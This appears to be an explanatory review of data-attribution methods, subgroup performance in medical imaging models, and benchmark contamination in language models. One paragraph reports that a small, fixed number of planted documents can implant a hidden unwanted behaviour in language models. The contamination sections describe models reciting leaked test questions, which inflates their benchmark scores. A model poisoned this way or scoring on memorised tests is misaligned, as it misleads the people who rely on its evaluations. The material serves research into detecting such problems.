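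There is also a counterexample to the advice to prefer models that reveal less about patients. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) adapted one foundation model, Rad-DINO, in several ways without changing its original parameters. They tested the results on Boston images resampled to balance the demographic groups while preserving disease rates. The most elaborate method had the highest AUC for all eight labels and made race easiest to predict, but it did not consistently widen or narrow the performance gaps between groups. When they used only the network's early layers, race was hardest to predict and the gaps were largest.

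The two results may be compatible, because Yang and colleagues compared error rates at a threshold, while Gupta and colleagues compared AUCs, which do not change when all of one group's scores shift together. Gupta and colleagues also used a single dataset, so their study does not test whether the advice helps at a new hospital. It does show that measuring how well a model's features predict race is no substitute for directly measuring its errors by race.

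A model with a wider gap may also perform better for everyone. *Advancing human-centric AI for robust X-ray analysis through holistic self-supervised learning* reports that the foundation model RayDINO was more sensitive than two older models to whether its training images came from patients of the same sex as the test patients. But when the researchers adapted it with images of women only and tested it on men, its AUC was higher than the older models' (for example, 0.853 against 0.842 on the NIH images). A hospital that simply chose the model with the smallest gap would have picked one that was worse for men.

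Foundation models are also sensitive to equipment. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025), images of tissue samples tended to cluster by scanner rather than by sample. But the review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a model's features may contain information about a hospital or scanner that its predictions do not use. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026), a study of brain scans, therefore repeats the site-recognition test on an untrained network and on the raw images as controls. As its title indicates, the site was recognisable before the network had learned anything from data. Without such controls, a tester could wrongly attribute information already in the images to the training data.

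## Experiments that retrain a model on altered data

The most direct way to find out whether training data caused a behaviour is to change the data, train the model again and measure the difference. Dixon and colleagues did this when they added harmless comments to a toxicity classifier's training data. Retraining requires the data, the training code and enough computing power for repeated runs. Researchers therefore often look for ways to predict its effects with less computation, and check the predictions against a limited number of real runs.

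### Runs that differ only in the random seed

Because the random seed alone can change how a model behaves, experimenters need to measure that variation first, as a control.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same photographs with different random seeds. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on held-out photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On strongly pixelated versions of those photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the held-out photographs had no clear correlation with its accuracy on the pixelated versions. A larger model that had first learned from a much bigger collection was more accurate but not more predictable. The standard deviation of its accuracy was 1.9 points on photographs with altered contrast, compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones.

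Seeds also affect stereotypes in language models. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of Google's language model BERT and fine-tuned each one 20 times (fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, more specific dataset). The task was to rate how similar two sentences are, and all 100 models did about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with people's ratings. The team then checked whether the models rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between a model's preference and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. In a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, models fine-tuned from the same copy of BERT tended to have similar gender associations. A company that fine-tunes one pretrained model many times will therefore see only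 part of the variation.

Among ten copies of a skin-condition classifier trained with different random seeds, accuracy on one of the darker skin types varied more than accuracy on random groups of the same size usually would (p = 0.03). For a lighter type, chance could explain the variation. This is weak evidence from one exploratory test, but it suggests that a gap between subgroups in one trained model may partly depend on the model's seed.

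Such variation limits what a single retraining can show. Suppose a developer removes some training data, retrains once and finds that accuracy on pixelated photographs has changed by 4 points. If the standard deviation between seeds is 2.4 points, the difference between two runs on identical data has a standard deviation of 2.4 × √2, or 3.4 points, so a 4-point change could easily be due to chance. With ten runs on each version of the data, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 1.1 points, and the same change would be good evidence that removing the data affected accuracy.

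Retraining can also show whether a behaviour was necessary for good performance. D'Amour and colleagues studied networks that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. The networks relied partly on the time of day, some copies more than others. In a preliminary test, a network trained without the time information performed equally well on held-out data.

### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, used retraining on a large scale to estimate how one output depends on every training example. They drew a random subset of the training data, trained a model from scratch on it and recorded its output for one chosen test image. After many repetitions, they fitted a linear function that predicts the output from the list of included examples:

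predicted output = θ₀ + the sum of θᵢ over every example *i* in the subset

Each weight θᵢ estimates how much including example *i* raises or lowers the output, and θ₀ is a constant. The output was the margin, which is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong class, so a positive margin means a right answer. One test image probably depends on only a few training images, so the fitting procedure also penalised large weights in a way that sets many of them to zero.

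Suppose there are four training images, A to D, and a developer trains one model on each possible pair.

| Training images | Measured margin | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 4.2 | 4 |
| A, C | 3.0 | 3 |
| A, D | 0.8 | 1 |
| B, C | 0.8 | 1 |
| B, D | −1.0 | −1 |
| C, D | −1.8 | −2 |

With no constant and no penalty, the best-fitting weights are 3 for A, 1 for B, 0 for C and −2 for D. For a model trained on all four images, the function predicts a margin of 3 + 1 + 0 − 2 = 2. Without A, the predicted margin falls to −1, which means the model would answer wrongly, and without D it rises to 4. The developer can check these predictions by training a model on each set.

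Real datasets require far more runs. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 models on random halves of the data. Training each model took 17 seconds on one graphics processor, so a machine with eight needed about a week. They could reuse the same models for every test image. On new random subsets, the predicted outputs correlated with the average measured outputs at more than 0.99.

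The weights also showed that many predictions depend on a small number of training images. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images, or 0.4% of the data, made models give the wrong answer. Changing the labels of 35 images had the same effect. The held-out score doesn't measure this dependence, because it counts an answer that relies on a few dozen examples the same as one supported by many.

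However, a linear function cannot represent every kind of dependence. Suppose images A and B are near-duplicates, and the margin is 1 point higher if at least one of them is in the training set. Removing either one from the full dataset changes nothing, but removing both lowers the margin by 1. A linear function fitted to random halves of the dataset gives each image a weight of about 0.5, because the other copy is missing half the time. The function then correctly predicts the effect of removing both, but it wrongly predicts a loss of 0.5 from removing one. The weights also describe the average over many training runs, so they do not explain why one particular model gave an answer that most retrained copies would not give.

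### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of removing one example without retraining at all. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted this older statistical technique to modern machine learning. It uses the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on an example. For *n* training examples, the estimated change in the loss on a test example after removing training example *z* is

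(1/*n*) × ∇L(test)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(*z*)

∇L(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on *z*, a list of numbers showing how that loss would change if each parameter alone increased slightly. ∇L(test) is the corresponding gradient for the test example. H is the Hessian, a table that describes how the average training loss curves as the parameters change, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. The raised T means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

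One way to understand the formula is to picture the average training loss as a bowl with the trained parameters at the bottom, where the slopes of all the examples cancel out. Removing *z* takes away its share of the slope, so the bottom moves. It moves further in directions where the bowl is shallower, and multiplying by H⁻¹ accounts for this. The gradient on the test example then converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the test loss.

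In the simplest case, a model's only parameter is the number it predicts for everyone, and its loss on each example is half the squared error. With the training values 1, 2, 3 and 6, the best prediction is their average, 3. The curvature is 1 and the gradient for the value 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so the estimated shift from removing it is −3/4, for a new prediction of 2.25. Retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives 2. The estimated shift is too small because the formula extrapolates from a tiny change in the example's weight. This error is large with four examples but negligible with thousands.

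Calculating H⁻¹ directly is impractical for large networks, because a model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Koh and Liang instead approximated the product of H⁻¹ and the test gradient, which they could reuse for every training example. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the estimates closely matched the results of removing examples and retraining.

The derivation assumes that the bowl has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Neither is usually true of deep networks. Their loss has many low regions with flat directions, so H may have no inverse, and developers often stop training before it reaches a minimum. A new run may also end up in a different low region. Koh and Liang obtained encouraging results for a small network too, but they continued training from the existing parameters after removing an example, which made the network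 more likely to stay in the same region.

Later tests were less favourable. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found the estimates fairly accurate for small networks but often wrong for deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) offers an explanation. The estimates match retraining poorly, but they closely match the effect of adjusting the loss on one example while keeping the parameters and outputs near those of the trained model. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted this second quantity for language models because it is well defined even if training has not finished. This quantity is useful for studying a trained model, but a tester cannot use it to estimate the effect of retraining without the example. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*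 (2026) still describes the original form as performing poorly in practice.

### TRAK and the scoring of estimates

TRAK, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, developed as a cheaper alternative to datamodels, works in five steps:

1. It replaces the network with a linear approximation around its trained parameters. Each example's gradient then serves as its input.
2. It shortens the gradients, which may have millions of entries, by multiplying them by a random table of numbers. This approximately preserves how similar any two gradients are.
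3. It applies a known formula for removing an example from logistic regression, a simple type of linear classifier. The score for training example *i* is φ(test)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Here φ is a shortened gradient, Φ is the table of all the training examples' shortened gradients, and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the right answer for example *i*.
4. It averages the results over several models trained on random subsets, which reduces the effect of the seed.
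5. It sets small scores to zero.

The middle part of the formula plays the same role as H⁻¹ in an influence function, but shortening the gradients makes it small enough to calculate. The factor 1 − pᵢ gives little weight to examples the model already classifies confidently.

Park and colleagues tested attribution methods by retraining models. For each dataset, they drew 100 random halves of the training data, trained five models on each half and averaged their outputs. An attribution method predicts the output for each half by adding up the scores of the examples in it. They scored each method by the rank correlation between predicted and measured outputs, which is 1 if both put the halves in the same order and about 0 if the predictions are unrelated to the measured outputs. On average, TRAK did about as well as datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation.

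Rank correlation measures only whether a method puts deletions in the right order. A method that predicts that three deletions will raise the loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 scores a perfect 1 even if the true increases are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.2. This is too lenient for a developer who wants to know whether a deletion will make a model fail an acceptance criterion, because that depends on the size of the change. Removing random subsets is also a different test from removing a whole source or all the examples from one subgroup.

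Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, achieved much higher scores by fixing every random choice in training and predicting how that particular model would have turned out with different data. When the seed varies, some of the difference between models does not come from the data, and no attribution method can predict that part. MAGIC works backwards through the whole training run to calculate how the final output would respond to a small change in each example's weight. When they removed random 1% subsets of the CIFAR-10 data, the rank correlation between MAGIC's predictions and real retraining was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a small language model that they fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

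MAGIC requires a training procedure in which small changes to the data have smooth effects, and many standard procedures need modification to meet this condition. It also needs a separate backward pass for every output, and each pass takes about as much compute as training the model again. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute needed by combining several outputs in one pass and estimating the individual results from a limited number of combinations. With the same compute, its estimates were better than those of existing methods for a small image classifier and a 92-million-parameter language model, which is very small by current standards.

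### When subgroup balance matters

Attribution methods estimate the effect of individual examples, but developers more often have to decide how much data to collect from each subgroup. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested the common assumption that a model will do better on a subgroup if more of its training data come from that subgroup. They changed the subgroups' shares of the training data while keeping the total amount fixed.

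They used four classification tasks: telling even from odd in red and green handwritten digits, detecting pleural effusion in the Boston chest X-rays, recognising malignant lesions in photographs of skin, and detecting toxicity in the forum comments that Borkan and colleagues had collected. For each attribute, such as sex, they divided the data into two subgroups and made 11 training sets, raising one subgroup's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They fine-tuned nine models on each training set, one for each combination of three pretrained models and three random selections of data, and fitted a straight line to each subgroup's results.

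The table shows the estimated gain in accuracy on a subgroup when its share of the training data rises from 0% to 100%, averaged over the two subgroups. Accuracy is the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases. The researchers retrained the whole network.

| Data | Attribute | Gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Frontal or side view | 3.4 |
| Chest X-rays | Portable or fixed scanner | 2.6 |
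| Chest X-rays | Age | 0.9 |
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 0.4 |
| Chest X-rays | Random split | 0.0 |
| Skin lesions | Source of the images | 12.9 |
| Skin lesions | Part of the body | 8.2 |
| Skin lesions | Sex | 5.8 |
| Skin lesions | Random split | −1.0 |
| Comments | Mention of sexual orientation | 9.4 |
| Comments | Mention of race | 3.7 |
| Comments | Mention of gender | 2.3 |
| Comments | Random split | 0.8 |

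The random splits serve as a control. Belonging to a random group should have no effect, so gains or losses of about one point in the skin and comment data may be due to chance. Sex had almost no effect on the X-ray results. A model fine-tuned only on men did about as well on women as one fine-tuned only on women. Sex mattered much more for skin lesions. The effects also depended on how much of the network the researchers retrained. When they retrained only the last layer, the gain for the source of the skin images fell from 12.9 points to 2.0.

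Alloula and colleagues tested three common explanations for why some subgroups benefit more than others: the pretraining data contained few examples of them, the pretrained model did badly on them, or positive and negative cases were unevenly distributed. None correlated consistently with the benefit across the datasets. In the comment data, however, the second and third correlated strongly with it (0.93 and 0.95 in absolute value), so they may still hold for some tasks.

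The better predictor was how differently the pretrained model represents the two subgroups. Alloula and colleagues took the list of numbers that the model computes for each input just before its last layer, and compared these lists for inputs with the same correct answer but from different subgroups. They measured the difference between the two distributions of lists by total variation distance, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. In the digit experiment, the model represented red and green digits similarly, and changing the mix of colours hardly affected accuracy. Digits below five and the other digits were about twice as far apart as red and green digits, and accuracy on either group fell sharply as its share approached zero.

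They also proved that when only the last layer changes and the distance is at most ε, two fine-tuned models' accuracies on a subgroup can differ by at most 2ε plus the difference in their overall accuracy. This guarantee is weak in practice, since the average distance between low and high digits was 0.17, which would allow a difference of 34 percentage points even with equal overall accuracy.

The measured correlations are therefore the stronger evidence. When the researchers retrained whole networks, the correlation between distance and sensitivity to the mix ranged from 0.33 to 0.93, depending on the dataset and the type of training. Each correlation is based on only a few attributes, as few as five for the skin data. To test for a causal link, the researchers penalised the distance during pretraining. The distance fell by about 13%, and the effect of the mix on accuracy fell from about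 one percentage point to zero. This is consistent with a causal link, but the effect was small to begin with.

They then tried using the measure to choose which attributes to balance first in the training data of two radiology foundation models. View and scanner type ranked above sex and race. Balancing by view or scanner type raised average subgroup accuracy by about three percentage points, while balancing by sex or race made little difference. A developer with a limited budget could use the measure to decide which images to collect.

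The result does not justify ignoring small subgroups. Alloula and colleagues warn that developers could misuse it to avoid collecting data from marginalised groups, and that estimates of the distance are unreliable for small samples. Their subgroups were also coarse, such as white and non-white patients, so a training mix that makes no difference to accuracy at that level may still affect accuracy within one of the groups. A model can also be much less accurate for one subgroup even when changing the mix does not affect its accuracy. Developers would then have to look for another cause, such as poorer labels or harder cases.

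### Attribution in large language models

A large language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection, a stage called pretraining. Repeating pretraining for every deleted document is infeasible, so researchers usually check attribution methods on fine-tuned or much smaller models. *DATE-LM* (2025) planted false statements in the training data, for example by replacing Italy with Canada, then removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each subject and retrained the models. The retrained models repeated the false statements less often when attribution methods had chosen the examples than when simpler methods had.

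*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) includes a stricter check, in which the model is retrained from scratch after 20, 50 or 100 examples are removed. But the check covers only four test samples, and the training set has fewer than 20,000 examples. A check this small can reveal a bad method, but it provides little evidence of how reliable a good one would be on a commercial model.

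Repeated information is particularly difficult to trace because a large text collection may state the same fact in dozens of articles. To study this, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter language model on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function. Only the fine-tuning documents could have taught the model these facts, so the researchers knew which documents an attribution method should find. They measured recall, the share of those documents that a method ranked at the top.

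TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50. The recall of EK-FAC, a version of influence functions that simplifies the Hessian, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. When the researchers also added documents worded like the test questions but about other functions, TRAK's recall dropped almost to zero. A simple keyword search did well throughout because each made-up function had a unique name, a clue that real questions often lack.

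Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the way these methods score a document. Only a few tokens (words or parts of words) state the fact, but the methods average over all of them. The usual loss makes this worse because it multiplies each token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to that token. A key token that the model has learned to predict with 99% probability therefore gets only 1% of the weight it would have without this factor. For one simple method, recall was 0.01 at first, 0.30 when the researchers counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens, 0.35 when they changed the loss to remove the factor, and 1.00 when they did both. The changed loss also improved results by up to 4.9 times on a separate benchmark that used real retraining.

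High recall does not show that deleting a document would change the model. If 50 documents teach the same fact, removing one may have no effect, even though each counts as a correct answer in this test. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that a document can also influence an answer without stating the fact. They distinguish between finding data that contributed to a behaviour, explaining why the data contributed, and showing that changing the data would help.

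Matlin and colleagues' main example is an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic output from a language model with 160 million parameters. Deleting the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model 21% worse on a standard measure of how well it predicts ordinary text. Common words and stray tokens in harmless documents had received high scores along with toxic passages. When the researchers corrected for this and suppressed about 2% of the tokens during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level in models of up to a billion parameters. Matlin and colleagues note that all these tests used the same text collection, so the rule for selecting tokens might not work on another one.

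Small amounts of data can also have large effects. In 2025 researchers reported that the number of planted documents needed to give a language model a hidden unwanted behaviour stayed nearly constant as the models and their training sets grew. A source's share of the data is therefore a poor guide to its possible effect. The same number of documents could make up one in 10,000 of a small training set but one in a million of a set a hundred times larger. Deleting a random 1% of the data would leave nearly all of the planted documents in place, so a good score on random deletions might not show whether an attribution method can detect the effect of such a small group of documents.

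### What outsiders cannot test

People who can use a model only through an online service can run stress tests on it, but they can't run any of the experiments above. They usually have access to only one trained version, so if they find a performance gap between subgroups, they can't tell whether another training run on the same data would have produced it too.

Researchers who can download a model can fine-tune it with different seeds and different mixes of subgroups, and measure how differently it represents those subgroups. This may show how the model will respond to further training, but not which pretraining documents caused its existing behaviour. To identify those documents, they would need the original data, the training code, and enough computing power to check at least some of their estimates by retraining. Experiments on smaller models with public data can show that a type of dependence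 is possible, but can't establish that a particular commercial model has it.

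## Language models and test questions found in their training data

A benchmark is a shared test set that developers use to compare models. Contamination can raise a model's score on a benchmark without improving the underlying skill. Testers can seldom retrain a large language model without the questions, so they often write new questions of the same kind and compare the model's scores on the old and new sets. The comparison works only if the new questions are no harder than the old ones, and an earlier experiment with image classifiers showed that this is difficult to ensure.

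### Rebuilt test sets for image classifiers

By 2018, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost a decade. Although they did not train on the test images, they used test scores to choose designs and settings, so the winning designs might have suited those images better than others. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) and did the same for ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, including the instructions for the people who checked the labels. Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

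The ranking of the models hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, a model's new accuracy was roughly 1.69 times its old accuracy, minus 72.7 points. A model that scored 90% on the old images would score about 79% on the new ones, and one that scored 95% would score about 88%, so a lead of five points would grow to more than eight. If years of choosing models by their test scores had inflated the results, the newest models should have lost the most, but they lost the least. Recht and colleagues therefore considered reuse of the test set an unlikely cause of the drop, although they could not rule out a loss that affected all models equally.

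Recht and colleagues attributed models' lower scores on their new ImageNet test set to small differences in how people had selected the images. For ImageNet, paid workers looked at grids of candidate photographs and picked those that showed, for example, a goldfish. The share of workers who pick an image is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how easy the image is to recognise. Recht and colleagues assembled three versions of the new test set, all with correct labels. Compared with the original images, models scored 2.1 points higher on the version with an average selection frequency of 0.93, 3.2 points lower at 0.85, and 11.8 points lower at 0.73. The 0.73 version was the main test set because its selection frequency was closest to the original's 0.71.

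The new images matched the originals less closely than they seemed to, as Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues show in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020). Only about ten workers had judged each image, so its measured selection frequency depended partly on chance. They compare this to flipping many fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The kept coins look like coins that always land heads, but they are still fair. In the same way, the new candidate photographs came from a pool with many unclear images, and some of these were included because their measured frequencies were too high by chance. When 40 workers judged each image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this bias reduced the unexplained drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 3.6, give or take 1.5, which suggests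 that most of the apparent failure to generalise came from the way the test set was matched.

### GSM1k

In 2021 OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. By 2024 it had become a standard benchmark, and copies were all over the internet. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, and kept them unpublished.

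Zhang and colleagues used no language model at any stage of making the new problems. They matched the difficulty of GSM8K mainly by the number of steps in the solution. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with a given estimated number of steps and wrote a new problem with the same number. Other people then solved the problems without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers discarded any problem on which the answers disagreed. This and a final quality check left 1,375 of the original 2,108 problems. The researchers then removed more until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because language models make more mistakes with large numbers.

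Two checks with people suggest that the new problems match the old ones well. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set may even be slightly easier. Zhang and colleagues also tested two language models from before GSM8K's publication and found little difference between the sets. This is weaker evidence, because one of the models, GPT-2, solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either set and so could hardly have shown a difference.

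The table gives results for nine of the models. A positive gap means the model did better on the old problems. The last column shows the same comparison with a different prompt, whose worked examples did not come from GSM8K.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap, points | Gap with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
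| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April) | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 18.7% | 21.7% | −3.1 | 6.4 |

With test sets of this size, chance alone can easily produce a gap of two or three points, so the results for single models are weak evidence unless the gap is large. The prompt also affects the results. DeepSeek-Math's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 18.7% to 76.0% with the other prompt, and a gap in the opposite direction appeared. The pattern across model families is more reliable. Nearly every version of Phi and Mistral did better on the old problems, while the strongest models of the time did about equally well on both sets.

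Strong models may have avoided a gap because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because the models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and keeping the benchmark out of only the largest model's training data would be odd. Even the models with large gaps solved many of the new problems, and Phi-2 got half of them right.

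### What the likelihood of the old questions adds

A gap alone does not show that a model saw the questions. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how probable each model found the text of the GSM8K test set. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, and text that it met in training tends to get higher probabilities. For a text with *c* characters, the measure is

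(1/*c*) × the sum of log p(token | earlier tokens)

Dividing by the number of characters makes likelihoods comparable across models that use different tokens. Across models, the per-character likelihood had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the gap (p = 0.03). The paper's abstract gives 0.36 as the squared correlation, which would make the correlation 0.6, but the p-value fits 0.36 better. If the correlation is 0.36, likelihood accounts for only about 13% of the variation in rank.

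One exception was Math-Shepherd, which had one of the largest gaps but gave the test questions a fairly low likelihood. Its developers had trained it with a second model that grades each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the grader passed on information about the right reasoning without the questions themselves. The Llemma models, also exceptions, gave the questions a high likelihood but had almost no gap. Their training data are public and contain a few GSM8K questions, so a small leak does not necessarily raise the score. Developers can also inflate a score without any leak, by training on similar problems or by releasing whichever version of a model does best on the benchmark.

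The rebuilt ImageNet set is a reason to ask whether GSM1k could be harder in some way that nobody matched. *Excess Separability* (2026) raises this possibility and proposes checking whether a program can tell the two sets apart by their surface features. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats the results as evidence of exposure in particular models, without ruling out other causes. But a generally harder set should have lowered the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus as well. GSM1k could still be harder only for weaker models, and Zhang and colleagues collected human solving times from 14 people, too few to exclude that.

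### Gaps and leaks in newer models

Some newer models still score lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports drops of 2–7% for the SDAR-Chat models, with the four-billion-parameter version falling from 86.1% to 82.6%. The comparison has lost most of its use for the strongest models, because the best GSM8K scores had already passed 95% by June 2024, leaving little room for a gap.

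*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested four small models by checking whether seeing other examples from a dataset made them less confident about the next one, a sign that they had already learned the dataset. This happened for between 21% and 78% of GSM8K problems, but for none in a version with redefined arithmetic operators. The paper concludes that the models had memorised the original text. The comparison is weaker evidence for this than the paper suggests, because examples of an unfamiliar operator would make any model more confident, regardless of what it had memorised.

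Stronger evidence comes from models that write out test questions missing from their prompts. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers gave four base models (models with pretraining but little or no further training) a few solved examples and a test question, then let them continue past the answer. Some produced the next questions in the test set, in order. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model produced both the complete question and its reference answer. The share of GSM8K questions leaked was 0.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 4.4% for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, 5.1% for Tencent's Hy3-preview and 80.1% for Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash. ERNIE also reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and copied a spelling mistake from one of them.

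The researchers then rescored each model with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first place to last, while DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0% to 76.5%. This penalty is too harsh to estimate skill, because a model might have solved some of the leaked questions by itself. ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only 19.9% of the questions could still earn credit, so it answered about 86% of those correctly. It also solved all six remaining HumanEval problems. Those figures don't measure its skill either, since the remaining questions were probably in the training data too and the model merely failed to recite them. Measuring ERNIE's skill would require new questions.

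### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code from before its repair, and its changes must pass tests that it can't see. Many of the original tasks were vague or had faulty tests, so OpenAI paid engineers to review 1,699 of them, with three engineers per task. In August 2024 it released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented as a more reliable measure.

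In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is faulty tasks. Engineers re-examined 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's older models often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. For example, some tests rejected correct repairs because they required a particular function name that the task description didn't mention.

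The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that the Django project had added this parameter around version 4.1. To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. GPT-5 had access to the answers, so a second model checked that its prompts had not revealed them. All three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks, and Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number.

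OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks that each model remembered, so its examples prove that the models had seen some tasks but not how much this raised their scores. Later results allow a rough bound. If 82 of the 500 tasks (59.4% of 138) were as close to impossible as OpenAI believed, a model without inside knowledge could reach about 83.6%. But a June 2026 table by R&D World (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a score of 95.5%, so it must have passed at least about 60 of the faulty tasks. The score alone doesn't show whether the model remembered the repairs or later versions of the software, whether it guessed conventional names correctly, or whether OpenAI's engineers judged some tasks too severely.

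OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, after its questioning of models found fewer and milder cases of memorization there and no complete fix recalled from memory. The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. An automated review with human supervision had found 200 broken tasks, and engineers had found 249. OpenAI named no successor and called for new benchmarks written for the purpose by experienced developers. It had a commercial reason to doubt the test, since R&D World's table lists Mythos 5 at 80.3% and its own GPT-5.5 at 58.6%, but it had also published its examples for SWE-bench Verified in enough detail for anyone to check them.

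### Ways to detect or prevent contamination

| Method | What the tester needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap search | The training data | Misses paraphrases; flags harmless matches |
| Fresh or dated questions | New questions of equal difficulty, or a reliable cutoff date for the training data | A difference in difficulty looks like contamination |
| Reworded or altered questions | A changed version of each question | Small changes may not defeat memory; large ones may make the question harder |
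| Likelihood tests | The model's token probabilities | Predictable text also scores high |
| Asking for reproduction | The ability to prompt the model | A model may use what it cannot or will not recite |
| Private test set | An owner whom others trust | Outsiders cannot check the questions |

Few outsiders can search the training data. The developers of the OLMo models publish theirs, and *Gaperon* (2025) searched it for questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. OLMo-2 scored 11.0 points higher on humanities questions that appeared in its training data than on other humanities questions. But Llama-3.1-8B, which has different training data, had a gap of 14.2 points on the same questions. Its developers may have collected the same web pages, or widely circulated questions may be easier. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M, 2026)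 flagged 13.8% of 513 MMLU questions by text matching, without using any training data. The highest rate, 66.7% in philosophy, probably represents six of nine questions.

A search for exact copies of test questions in training data misses reworded ones. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) demonstrates this by rewording every GSM8K test question while keeping its numbers and answer, then deliberately training models on the reworded versions. A filter that removes only exact copies would let all of them through.

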